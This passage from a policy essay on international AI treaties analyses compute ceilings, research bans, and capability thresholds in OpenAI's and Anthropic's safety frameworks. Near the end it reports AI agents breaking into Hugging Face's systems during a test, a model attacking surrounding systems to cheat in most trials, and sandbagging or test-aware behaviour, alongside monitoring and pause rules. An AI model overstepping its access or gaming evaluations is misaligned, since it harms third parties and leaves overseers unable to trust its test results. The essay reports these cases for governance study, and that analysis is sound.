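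Lennart Heim's work shows how quickly the case for a particular measure can change. In 2024 he and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because post-training used so little compute. A year later he, Erben, Negele and a fourth researcher advised the Commission to count everything that adjusts the parameters of a released model. By then, DeepSeek had spent about 20 percent of the compute for one reasoning model on post-training. The four researchers wrote that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

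Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative avoids that problem but would be difficult to use between states. A government can demand a company's accounts, but it has no reliable way to audit spending at a rival's state laboratory, and Gessert and Cover thought budgets were among the things least suitable for arms limits. The nearest equivalent in a treaty would be to list the laboratories and data centres with the most chips and inspect all their work, including work below the compute threshold.

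## A proposed treaty with a low compute ceiling and a research ban

Under European and American law, large training runs that cross certain thresholds trigger duties but remain legal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would forbid such runs. The treaty combines a low ceiling on training compute with a ban on research into better training methods, because better methods would soon make the ceiling useless.

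All four authors work at MIRI. They believe that a superintelligence, an AI much better than people at every kind of thinking, would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with today's understanding. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which the authors think could take decades. They accept that no government is ready to sign such a treaty.

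### What the draft forbids

Article I forbids developing superintelligence by any means. The compute limits support this wider ban, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of chemicals support its general ban on chemical weapons. Unauthorised training that breaks the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended.

| Limit | Level | Rule above it |
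|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 operations | No training |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 operations | No further training of models that predate the treaty |
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 operations | Training only with advance approval and monitoring |
| Chip cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | Chips must stay in declared, monitored sites |

A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to show its code, its data and an estimate of the compute to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's permanent staff. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would then have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. They would check that the code used only techniques on the Technical Body's whitelist.

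That could mean many approvals, because many universities and small companies can afford a run of 10^22 operations. The MIRI Technical Governance Team estimates that a run of 10^24 operations costs about a million dollars, so a run of 10^22 should cost around $10,000. The Technical Body could exempt work it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the ceiling.

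The separate limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. The treaty could not stop people from using these models, but it could stop them from making large improvements. DeepSeek spent 20 percent of the compute for one of its reasoning models on post-training. The same share for a model like DeepSeek-R1 would be about 8 × 10^23 operations, eight times the limit.

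### Why the ceiling is below existing models

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. Developers can predict a larger model's loss, but loss does not show what the model will be able to do, and the predictions assume that methods and data stay the same. The MIRI Technical Governance Team calls its numbers a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 operations will be too few to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins, and that secret research afterwards will not make 10^22 enough.

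The ceiling would prohibit new training runs as large as those behind some models already in use. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10^24. The team does not consider such models dangerous in the relevant sense. It defends the low ceiling as a margin for error, since the danger may begin not far above today's frontier and methods will improve before any treaty takes effect.

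That margin could disappear quickly. If the treaty took effect in two years and the compute needed for a given capability fell 16-fold a year, a run of 10^24 operations would then achieve what takes 2.6 × 10^26 today, about four times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. If it fell threefold a year, the equivalent would be only 9 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues also describe a slower route to the treaty, starting with joint declarations and information exchanges, which would give methods still longer to improve.

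The proposal compares its ceiling to the Washington Treaty, which also set limits below what navies already had. That treaty made navies scrap ships, and the naval powers could watch one another do it. The AI draft, however, leaves existing models in use. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, a co-author of the draft, explains that deleting them would not work because developers routinely save many copies of a model during training, and no known method can prove to another country that every copy is gone.

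Leaving old models legal also gives developers a reason to train the largest model they can before the treaty begins. Barnett expects governments to respond similarly to the prospect of a ban, by stockpiling chips. A treaty could reduce the rush to train by setting the cut-off date for legal models earlier than its own start date, though people would still have the copies they had downloaded.

The lost benefits could be very large, because the treaty would hold back general models that might have helped with medicine, science or ordinary work. Scher and colleagues accept this loss. They argue that people could keep using existing models, that research on specific applications could continue, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is far more than governments tolerate from other technologies. This argument depends almost entirely on the size of the risk. Someone who puts the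 chance at one in a thousand, or thinks better safeguards could reduce it without a halt, could reasonably reject the treaty.

They grant that a shorter pause of five years might reduce the risk substantially, but do not think anyone can be confident that it would be enough. They would rather plan for a long halt that governments can end early.

### Sixteen chips and a hundredfold gap

The limit on chip clusters is meant to make secret training slow. An H100 chip can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about twice as many less precise 8-bit operations. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the top speed, which is also 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, sixteen H100s would perform about 1.4 × 10^21 operations a day, reaching 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in 730 days.

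Those figures are correct, though the assumed speed is fairly high. At 21 percent of the top speed, the average reported for EngGPT2, the longer run would take almost five years. But eight clusters sharing the work, with 128 chips in all, could finish in three months if they lost no time exchanging data.

The draft counts chips that work together on one task as a single cluster, wherever they are. This closes the gap in the old American export limits on computers. Inspectors would still have to find the chips, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that a limit of sixteen is probably not reliably enforceable.

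Better methods would make small clusters more useful. The ceiling is a hundred times the level at which monitoring starts, and the erosion formula gives the time until a capability that takes 10^24 operations today takes only 10^22:

t = ln 100 / ln g

The table also shows how long developers would have to wait after DeepSeek-V4-Pro's release in April 2026 before they could legally train an equally capable model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores about as well as GPT-5 and took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train.

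| g | Time for 10^24 to fall to 10^22 | Time for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's level to fall to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 10 months |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 7 months |

By the end of the period in the middle column, anyone with sixteen H100s could do in a week, without telling anyone, what the treaty forbids today. The Technical Body could lower the limits, and Scher and colleagues suggest it might have to cut the cluster size to eight chips. That would delay the problem by less than eight months, even at g = 3. After enough cuts, the limit would reach ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think nobody should.

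A halt lasting decades therefore depends on slowing the improvement in methods. For the hundredfold gap to last twenty years under fixed limits, the treaty would have to hold g to about 1.26, because 1.26^20 is roughly 100. Even if methods now improve only threefold a year, the research ban would have to prevent about four-fifths of that progress, measured on a logarithmic scale.

### The research ban

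Article VIII restricts four kinds of research: better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. The Technical Body would classify each restricted project as controlled (allowed under monitoring) or prohibited. Countries could not fund, host, publish or teach prohibited research.

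Scher and colleagues say research bans are normally a bad idea, but they give three reasons for making an exception. Steady progress would let dangerous training run on ever smaller clusters. Some advances come suddenly, and the transformer alone saved about as much compute as two years of ordinary progress. Someone might also find a completely different way to build AI that needs so little compute that the treaty's limits would do almost nothing.

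A compute cap might slow research by itself, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 past advances in pre-training used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each advance, it estimates the total operations and computing speed used for the experiments in the original paper.

About half of the 36 advances would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. Nine used a negligible number of operations, often because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently and so needed no full training run to test.

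| Advance | What it does | Total operations | Hardware speed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10^19 | Less than 0.1 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step in the transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 |
| ZeRO | Saves memory by dividing a model's parameters and related training values among many chips | Negligible | About 50 |

The last column converts Barnett's speed estimates at 989 trillion operations a second per chip. At the speed assumed in the draft treaty, sixteen H100s could repeat all the experiments in the original transformer paper in about 42 minutes. Neither the compute limits nor the chip limit would have stopped that work. The chip limit would have required the ZeRO experiments to run at a monitored site, even though they used very few operations in total.

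The study may understate how much a cap would slow research, because it counts the experiments in published papers but not failed attempts or later tests on larger models. Researchers also need more compute over time. Among advances that used a substantial number of operations, the total rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical advance of this kind will take 10^24 operations in 2028, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. The draft's limits would make such experiments much harder to hide.

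On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly. Under a cap, they could stop weak experiments early and look for ideas that work on small models. Barnett thinks a strict cap might even encourage methods that suit low-compute training, and these would weaken the treaty. The study covers only pre-training and two families of open-weight models, so it doesn't establish how much a cap would slow the whole field. But it does show that some of the most useful advances needed very little compute, so relying on a cap alone would be unwise.

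In *The Closing Window*, Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse, and the loss of control over existing chips only "difficult". Governments can search for hidden chips and bring them back under control, but they cannot make researchers forget a published method. A research ban can therefore preserve whatever gap exists when it begins, but cannot restore an earlier one. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

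### Checking what researchers do

Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre. In 1976, Gessert and Cover considered it one of the least suitable subjects for an arms limit, and the problem is worse for AI because much of the knowledge is already public. A small team could work on a prohibited method with ordinary computers and leave little for a satellite or an inspector to find.

Scher and colleagues reply that few people can do the most important work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad.

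The number of people to watch grows quickly once the ban covers more than frontier models. Around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, about a million work for the main chip companies, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Most would probably obey the law, especially if prohibited work could no longer bring them funding or a publication. A government running its own secret programme would be harder to stop. Barnett points out that a country might refuse to open its classified research to inspectors even if it was obeying the ban, and its rivals could not then be sure that it was.

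The whitelist would help somewhat. Inspectors who found an unfamiliar technique in a run above 10^22 operations would have evidence of forbidden research. Cheats would therefore keep such techniques out of declared runs and test them on small models. But many methods that work on small models fail on large ones, so cheats would know less about which of their discoveries were useful.

The draft cites precedents for restricting research. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its main test case in 1979. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed among themselves to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA. Scher and colleagues note that these examples show a restriction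 is possible but do not prove that it would work for AI.

AI systems that can do research would weaken the ban further, because interviews and employment records cover only people. The proposed treaty lets people keep using existing models because its drafters, writing in August 2025, did not think those models could greatly speed up work towards superintelligence. Models have improved since then. If a model that can do useful AI research exists when the treaty begins, inspectors will also have to watch what people use it for, which the drafters consider much harder than checking whether someone is training a new model.

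The ban would also give governments new powers over researchers and computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers, but think an uncontrolled race is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They propose narrow legal powers, openness and shared international control as safeguards. A government that already watches its scientists closely could easily use the treaty to justify watching them more.

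### Who can change the limits

The draft's emergency procedure is much faster than anything in the chemical weapons or ozone treaties. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the Technical Body, can immediately change the compute thresholds, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts thirty days unless the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, approves keeping it longer.

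Each Council member has a veto. If the Director-General lowered the ceiling because of a new discovery, either country could restore the old ceiling a month later by refusing to approve the change. The draft does not say whether the Director-General could then reissue the emergency order. The Council appoints the Director-General and can recall them.

Scher and colleagues present the vetoes as protection against pressure to weaken the treaty, since neither country can raise the ceiling alone. They also want a check on officials who might impose needless restrictions. Both are fair reasons, but a country can veto a necessary cut as easily as an unwise increase. It might veto a cut because the lower ceiling would make its planned training run illegal, or to gain something in another dispute.

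Keeping an emergency cut in force until both countries agreed to lift it would fix much of this, because one country's veto could no longer undo the cut. An increase would still need approval from both. However, both countries might refuse to give an international official so much power.

The Technical Body would at least have better evidence than regulators have today. Article XIII lets it test models trained within the limits. It could compare models trained with similar compute in different years to measure how quickly methods were improving, instead of relying on uncertain outside estimates of g. It would miss secret methods and see progress only after someone had trained a model.

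The Council can amend the main text on its own, by consensus. It has to send proposed amendments to the other parties with an explanation, and those parties can suggest changes but not vote. This avoids years of ratification, but it asks most countries to accept whatever the United States and China agree on. All the parties would meet to review the treaty every three years, far too rarely to keep a compute limit current.

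Any party can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host must then give access within 24 hours, but only if the Council approves by consensus. Read literally, this lets the United States or China veto an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have its intelligence services and its own verification programme, and the Technical Body must share all its information with that programme.

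To leave the treaty, a country would have to give twelve months' notice and, before it left, give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then tried to build a superintelligence, other parties could use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Scher and colleagues admit that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. It is hard to see how anyone could make a departing superpower surrender its chips, so these terms would probably work better against smaller countries.

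### Other proposed ceilings

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed earlier proposals, including those by the researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge, by Robert Trager and colleagues, and by the campaign group PauseAI. Most of the compute thresholds in these proposals trigger regulation. Some add a second threshold, above which only an international laboratory may train models.

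| Proposal | Operations | Rule above this level |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | Regulation |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 | Training only by a multinational consortium |
| Bilge | 10^23 | Training only by a joint international laboratory |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10^25 | No training |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | Regulation |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | Regulation |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Training only with approval |
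| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | No training |

The numbers are hard to compare because the proposals date from different years. Trager and colleagues suggested 10^24 in 2023, and Scher and colleagues chose the same number about two years later, when better methods let developers do much more with the same amount of compute. A proposed ceiling should therefore come with a date and a description of the methods its drafters had in mind.

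An international laboratory could preserve more of AI's benefits by continuing to build better models under shared control. But it would also keep advancing the frontier. Others would learn what was possible, and leaked methods or parameters would help them achieve it with less compute. Neither Scholefield and colleagues nor Scher and colleagues exempt such a laboratory in their proposals.

Miotti and Wasil would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review their threshold, while Heim and Koessler suggest revisions every couple of months. If each review restored the limit to its intended strictness, the limit would become up to 3 times too high between yearly reviews at g = 3, and up to 16 times too high at g = 16. With reviews every two months, it would become up to about 1.2 and 1.6 times too high, respectively.

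*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests a way to set each new compute ceiling. Experts would give models a broad set of capability tests and lower the ceiling when a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier ones. If a new model needed only a third of the compute, for example, they could cut the ceiling to a third of its previous level. The tests would only measure efficiency, so they would not have to identify every danger. The proposal calls for a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

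Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty instead of a fixed ban. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise a compute threshold. Governments would have to pause development of any model above it unless the institutes were satisfied that the model did not pose an unacceptable risk. Harmless models above the threshold could go ahead, whereas a fixed ceiling would block them. But the institutes would have to judge models while developers were still training them, and Scholefield and colleagues accept that current tests cannot certify a model as safe.

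## Limits on what AI models can do

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would depend on tests of what a model can do. A limit on capabilities does not loosen as training methods improve. For example, a ban on models that can break into well-defended computer systems unaided covers every such model, whether its developer used 10^26 operations or 10^24, and nobody has to estimate g to keep the ban current. The tests are less durable than the limit, because models can outgrow a test within months.

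Most experience with capability thresholds comes from AI companies, which have written them into their safety policies since 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds for severe risks (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU announced that they intended to define thresholds too.

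### How OpenAI defines dangerous abilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI graded each model before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the grade with safeguards was medium or below, and could keep developing it only if that grade was high or below.

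The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only the top two levels. A model reaches High if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented one. Severe harm here means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards for a High model before releasing it, and for a Critical model during development.

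The new version also changed several definitions.

| Ability | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack (Critical) | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software projects without human help | Does so in many well-defended critical systems |
| AI research (Critical) | Works fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a twofold gain in compute efficiency | Outperforms human research scientists, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
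| Surviving and copying itself | Critical | Under study, with no set response |
| Persuasion | Four levels | Removed from the framework |

The Critical threshold for cybersecurity changed more than one commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, suggested when it called the cybersecurity thresholds "essentially unchanged". A model now has to be able to break many important systems rather than all software, which is easier to reach and much easier to test. A few weeks of work might show that a model meets the new threshold, while no tester could have shown that it met the old one. The threshold for AI research became harder to reach, rising from a twofold efficiency gain to a fivefold acceleration lasting several months. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a twofold gain is under eight months of ordinary progress, far less than the new threshold requires.

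Some of the 2025 definitions include a fixed date for comparison. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice more help making a known biological or chemical weapon than the tools available in 2021 did. The date matters because models improve in small steps. If testers compared each model with the AI tools already on sale, each might add too little to cross the threshold, even after the series had made a dangerous ability common.

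The cybersecurity definitions have no such date and depend heavily on the word "hardened", meaning well defended. As companies use AI to find and repair flaws, hardened systems will become more difficult to attack, so the threshold will rise. That may be reasonable, since danger depends on defences as well as on the model, but two governments could easily disagree about which systems count as hardened.

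OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The naval escalator clauses worked similarly, though with weaker conditions.

### Anthropic's levels and its fourfold rule

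Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 applied to models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or textbook, or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not provide the safeguards a model's level required.

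The first version also required Anthropic to test again whenever effective compute rose fourfold, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, so a fourfold rise takes a little under seven months. If efficiency instead grows 16-fold a year, it takes four months. Tests therefore become more frequent when progress speeds up, without anyone revising the rule. The second version, from October 2024, kept the fourfold rule and lengthened the three-month interval to six months.

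Effective compute is hard to measure, but Anthropic uses it only to decide when to run a test. A measurement error would make the test early or late but would not change which abilities Anthropic considers dangerous. Testing on this schedule would still miss an ability that appeared and caused harm between two tests.

The third version of Anthropic's policy took effect in February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had become less willing to act alone on the old thresholds, even though no improvement in training methods had made them obsolete. An agreement binding its competitors could address this reluctance.

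### Cybersecurity from High to Critical

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. About seven months later, it classified another model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical. That was less time than the parties to the ozone treaty needed to bring an agreed adjustment into force.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| February | A model might be High | Released it, then strengthened its safeguards with each later launch |
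| 7 August | Astra might be Critical | Tightened security and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new rules |
| 18 August | No change | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | No change | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Announced a release that limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers |

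OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company acted in August because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Anthropic reasoned the same way in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. Under this approach, the developer must take precautions until the evidence shows that they are unnecessary.

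OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Not all of these precautions were a response to Astra's test results. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test, and the two-week pause followed that incident.

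OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for the Critical rating. Astra scored much higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and it found and used two unreported flaws during the test. Experts then tested it against a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

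Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI would respond to a Critical model by halting further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not specified any at the time. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in August 2026 it was still promising to do so. Some work on Astra continued under stricter controls that month, and the largest run restarted four days before OpenAI announced the Critical rating.

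According to the September announcement, the safeguards had to stop malicious users and quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. The announcement gives no general standard for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI judged that its own were, and according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it began the release on 3 September. The threshold did change the company's behaviour and caused some delay. It reads like a ceiling in the 2025 framework, but when a model reached it, OpenAI had to have safeguards in place and could still release the model.

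### Tests that models outgrow

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to full marks that its scores no longer distinguish them. Tier 4, the hardest section of Epoch AI's FrontierMath set of very hard mathematics problems, reached that point in just over a year. The best model scored about 5 percent when Epoch AI launched the section in July 2025. In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced it with a corrected set of 43 problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the new set in September and then solved the last problem that no model had solved. Epoch AI declared the section saturated.

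By one measure, AI models took less than six months to master ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded a best score of 0.5 percent for the models available at its launch in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation gave Astra two scores on the same day in September, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the puzzles to the model and manages what it can remember. The lower score came from a standard harness that the foundation uses to compare companies, and the higher one from a harness with memory features that OpenAI had designed. If a treaty banned models that scored above 80 percent, Astra's legality would have depended on which harness the testers used.

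A saturated test can still be used to enforce a limit. If a treaty banned models that could solve half the problems in Tier 4, inspectors could keep using the old test, since it would still separate permitted models from banned ones. They would need a new test only if the limit were above what the old one could measure, or if developers had trained their models on the answers. OpenAI had both problems with ExploitBench, its test of attacks on known flaws. Astra scored 100 percent, and the company suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI built a replacement from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs.

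METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR describes results above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, had already reached at least 16 hours. METR's current tasks could be used to test compliance with an eight-hour limit but not a 40-hour one.

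Longer tasks would help for a while. If a suite can measure tasks of up to H_max hours, the best model manages H hours, and that figure doubles every d months, the suite will last

d × log₂(H_max / H) months

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that the length of task AI models can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a test suite with tasks four times as long as the best model can manage would last eight months. If the best model can manage 16-hour tasks at the start, a suite meant to last sixteen months would need tasks of 256 hours, more than six working weeks each, and testers would need to know how long skilled people took to finish them.

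### A limit on prediction error

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a measure that has no full marks to reach. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that companies should compare models by their perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If L is the average loss, meaning the average of −ln p for the tokens that actually come next, then

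perplexity = e^L

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so a lower score is better. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level that none of them will pass until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He expects AI to help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027.

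Perplexity has two advantages as the basis for a ceiling. It automatically accounts for better pre-training methods, because a more efficient method lowers perplexity even if the developer uses no extra compute. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks this makes it much better than compute alone. Developers can also measure perplexity throughout a training run and stop at the agreed level, which they cannot do with most tests of dangerous abilities.

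The main weakness of a limit on perplexity is that a model can become much more capable without predicting text any better. Pachocki concedes that reasoning at length improves a model drastically but leaves its perplexity unchanged. A developer could therefore train up to the limit, then use reinforcement learning and more inference to take the model well beyond the ability the limit was meant to prevent. A ceiling on pre-training compute has the same weakness.

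Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies, because it depends on the test text and on how a model divides that text into tokens. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published values come from its own internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. Inspectors could reduce this problem by choosing fresh text after a training run and scoring every model per character instead of per token. But a developer might still deliberately raise its model's perplexity, for instance by leaving out training data that resembled the test.

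A limit on loss, a model's error in predicting text, is hard to set because nobody knows how low loss can go. Some text is impossible to predict, so the floor is above zero. If the floor were 1.0, a fall from 1.4 to 1.2 would halve the avoidable error, and so would the smaller fall from 1.2 to 1.1. Near the floor, a small mistake in setting the limit could permit a large gain in ability.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* builds a broader proposal on this measure, calling for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. For the first, they would mainly have to show that they could still monitor the model. This is closer to an arms limit than the company's own framework because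 it would restrict every developer, not only a careful one. However, OpenAI gave no number, and perplexity does not correspond to any task on which models and people can usefully be compared.

### The case against relying on tests

By the time a test shows that a model can attack well-defended systems, its parameters already exist and someone could steal them. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* describes Critical as the level at which a developer should stop training and ideally go back to an earlier saved version, or delete the model if necessary. As with models already in use, inspectors could not confirm that the model had been deleted.

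Developers can get some warning by testing smaller models and earlier versions from the same training run. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding that it has. These forecasts work best for abilities that improve smoothly. They would have given little warning of GPT-3's jump in arithmetic, and a dangerous skill could appear just as abruptly.

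Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. OpenAI tests its models at their highest settings, with the best available supporting software and with versions that rarely refuse dangerous requests. It still treats each result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find better ways to use it. A model that breaks into a hardened system in a test has shown that it can, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because the testers may have used the wrong method.

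Raman and colleagues recommend building a margin of safety into each threshold, because a model could become more capable as people learn to use it better after testing. A treaty meant to prevent fully automatic attacks might, for example, stop development when a model could carry out most of the steps with some human help. However, the margin also blocks models that would never have become dangerous. Its proper size depends on how much a model could gain after testing, which the testers don't know.

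A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's framework defines sandbagging as performance on a test that differs significantly from performance in real conditions, and calls for either finding methods that overcome the problem or assuming the highest plausible score. Tests of behaviour have a similar problem. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging if it took the situation to be real, but a model that suspected a trap might have behaved just as well.

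Under a treaty, a developer would have reason to want its model to score badly. It could train the model to fail on the subjects in the test and restore the ability afterwards with a little fine-tuning. OpenAI has less reason to do this under its own policy, since it wrote the policy and can change it. Inspectors would need access to the model's parameters so they could fine-tune it themselves and see whether a missing ability came back quickly.

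These objections support Heim and Koessler's recommendation to use compute and capability limits together, with compute as the first filter and tests to decide what happens next. OpenAI already uses both kinds of threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, relies on the compute thresholds in the law, while its Preparedness Framework uses capability thresholds instead.

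A treaty could combine a compute threshold with capability tests by requiring approval for runs above a certain size and further tests each time effective compute rose fourfold. A run that went from 10^24 to 10^26 operations with unchanged methods would need tests at three points along the way and another at the end. The threshold would still have to fall as methods improved, but setting it wrong would do less damage than under a compute ceiling alone, because regulators would use the test results to decide whether to stop a run.

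### What a treaty would need

OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has crossed one of its thresholds. An internal group reviews the tests and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. The group relies on what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" rather than a fixed score. This is sensible for a company because test scores can mislead, but a government could not accept a rival's holistic judgment of the rival's own model. A treaty would need joint testers with the authority to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a rule for what happens if they disagree.

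If each side could block an adverse finding about its own model, the limit would not bind anyone. The parties could instead do what OpenAI did in August 2026 and apply the restrictions until testers could rule out the dangerous ability. A disagreement would then leave the restrictions in place. Leading states would probably resist this, because a rival's testers could delay a harmless model by refusing to clear it.

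The testers would need access to models still in development, including those in military laboratories. Astra was already dangerous before OpenAI released it, and a state might never release a model it built for its own intelligence service. Giving testers this access could reveal secrets, which is the problem with inspections that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Some tests of what a model can do require secret information. One reason OpenAI does not set nuclear thresholds is that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. If the United States and China wanted to ban models that could help design a nuclear weapon, they would have to agree on test questions without showing each other the answers. They might do better to begin with cybersecurity, where both could watch a model attack a system they had built together for the test.

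The parties could not publish a capability test in advance, because developers would train their models on it, or train them to fail it. But a government would hardly let foreign inspectors stop its most valuable project because of a test it had never seen. To address both problems, the two sides could each contribute a large number of sealed tasks, draw some at random for each model, and retire them after use. They would need a permanent staff to keep writing new ones.

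The treaty would define the forbidden ability, and the joint staff would choose the tests and replace them without new ratification. The chemical weapons treaty already makes this division between its general ban and its schedules. For AI, the definition would need to specify how much human help, time and computing power the model may use, since a model that fails in an hour may succeed in a week.

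## Limits on the pace of AI development

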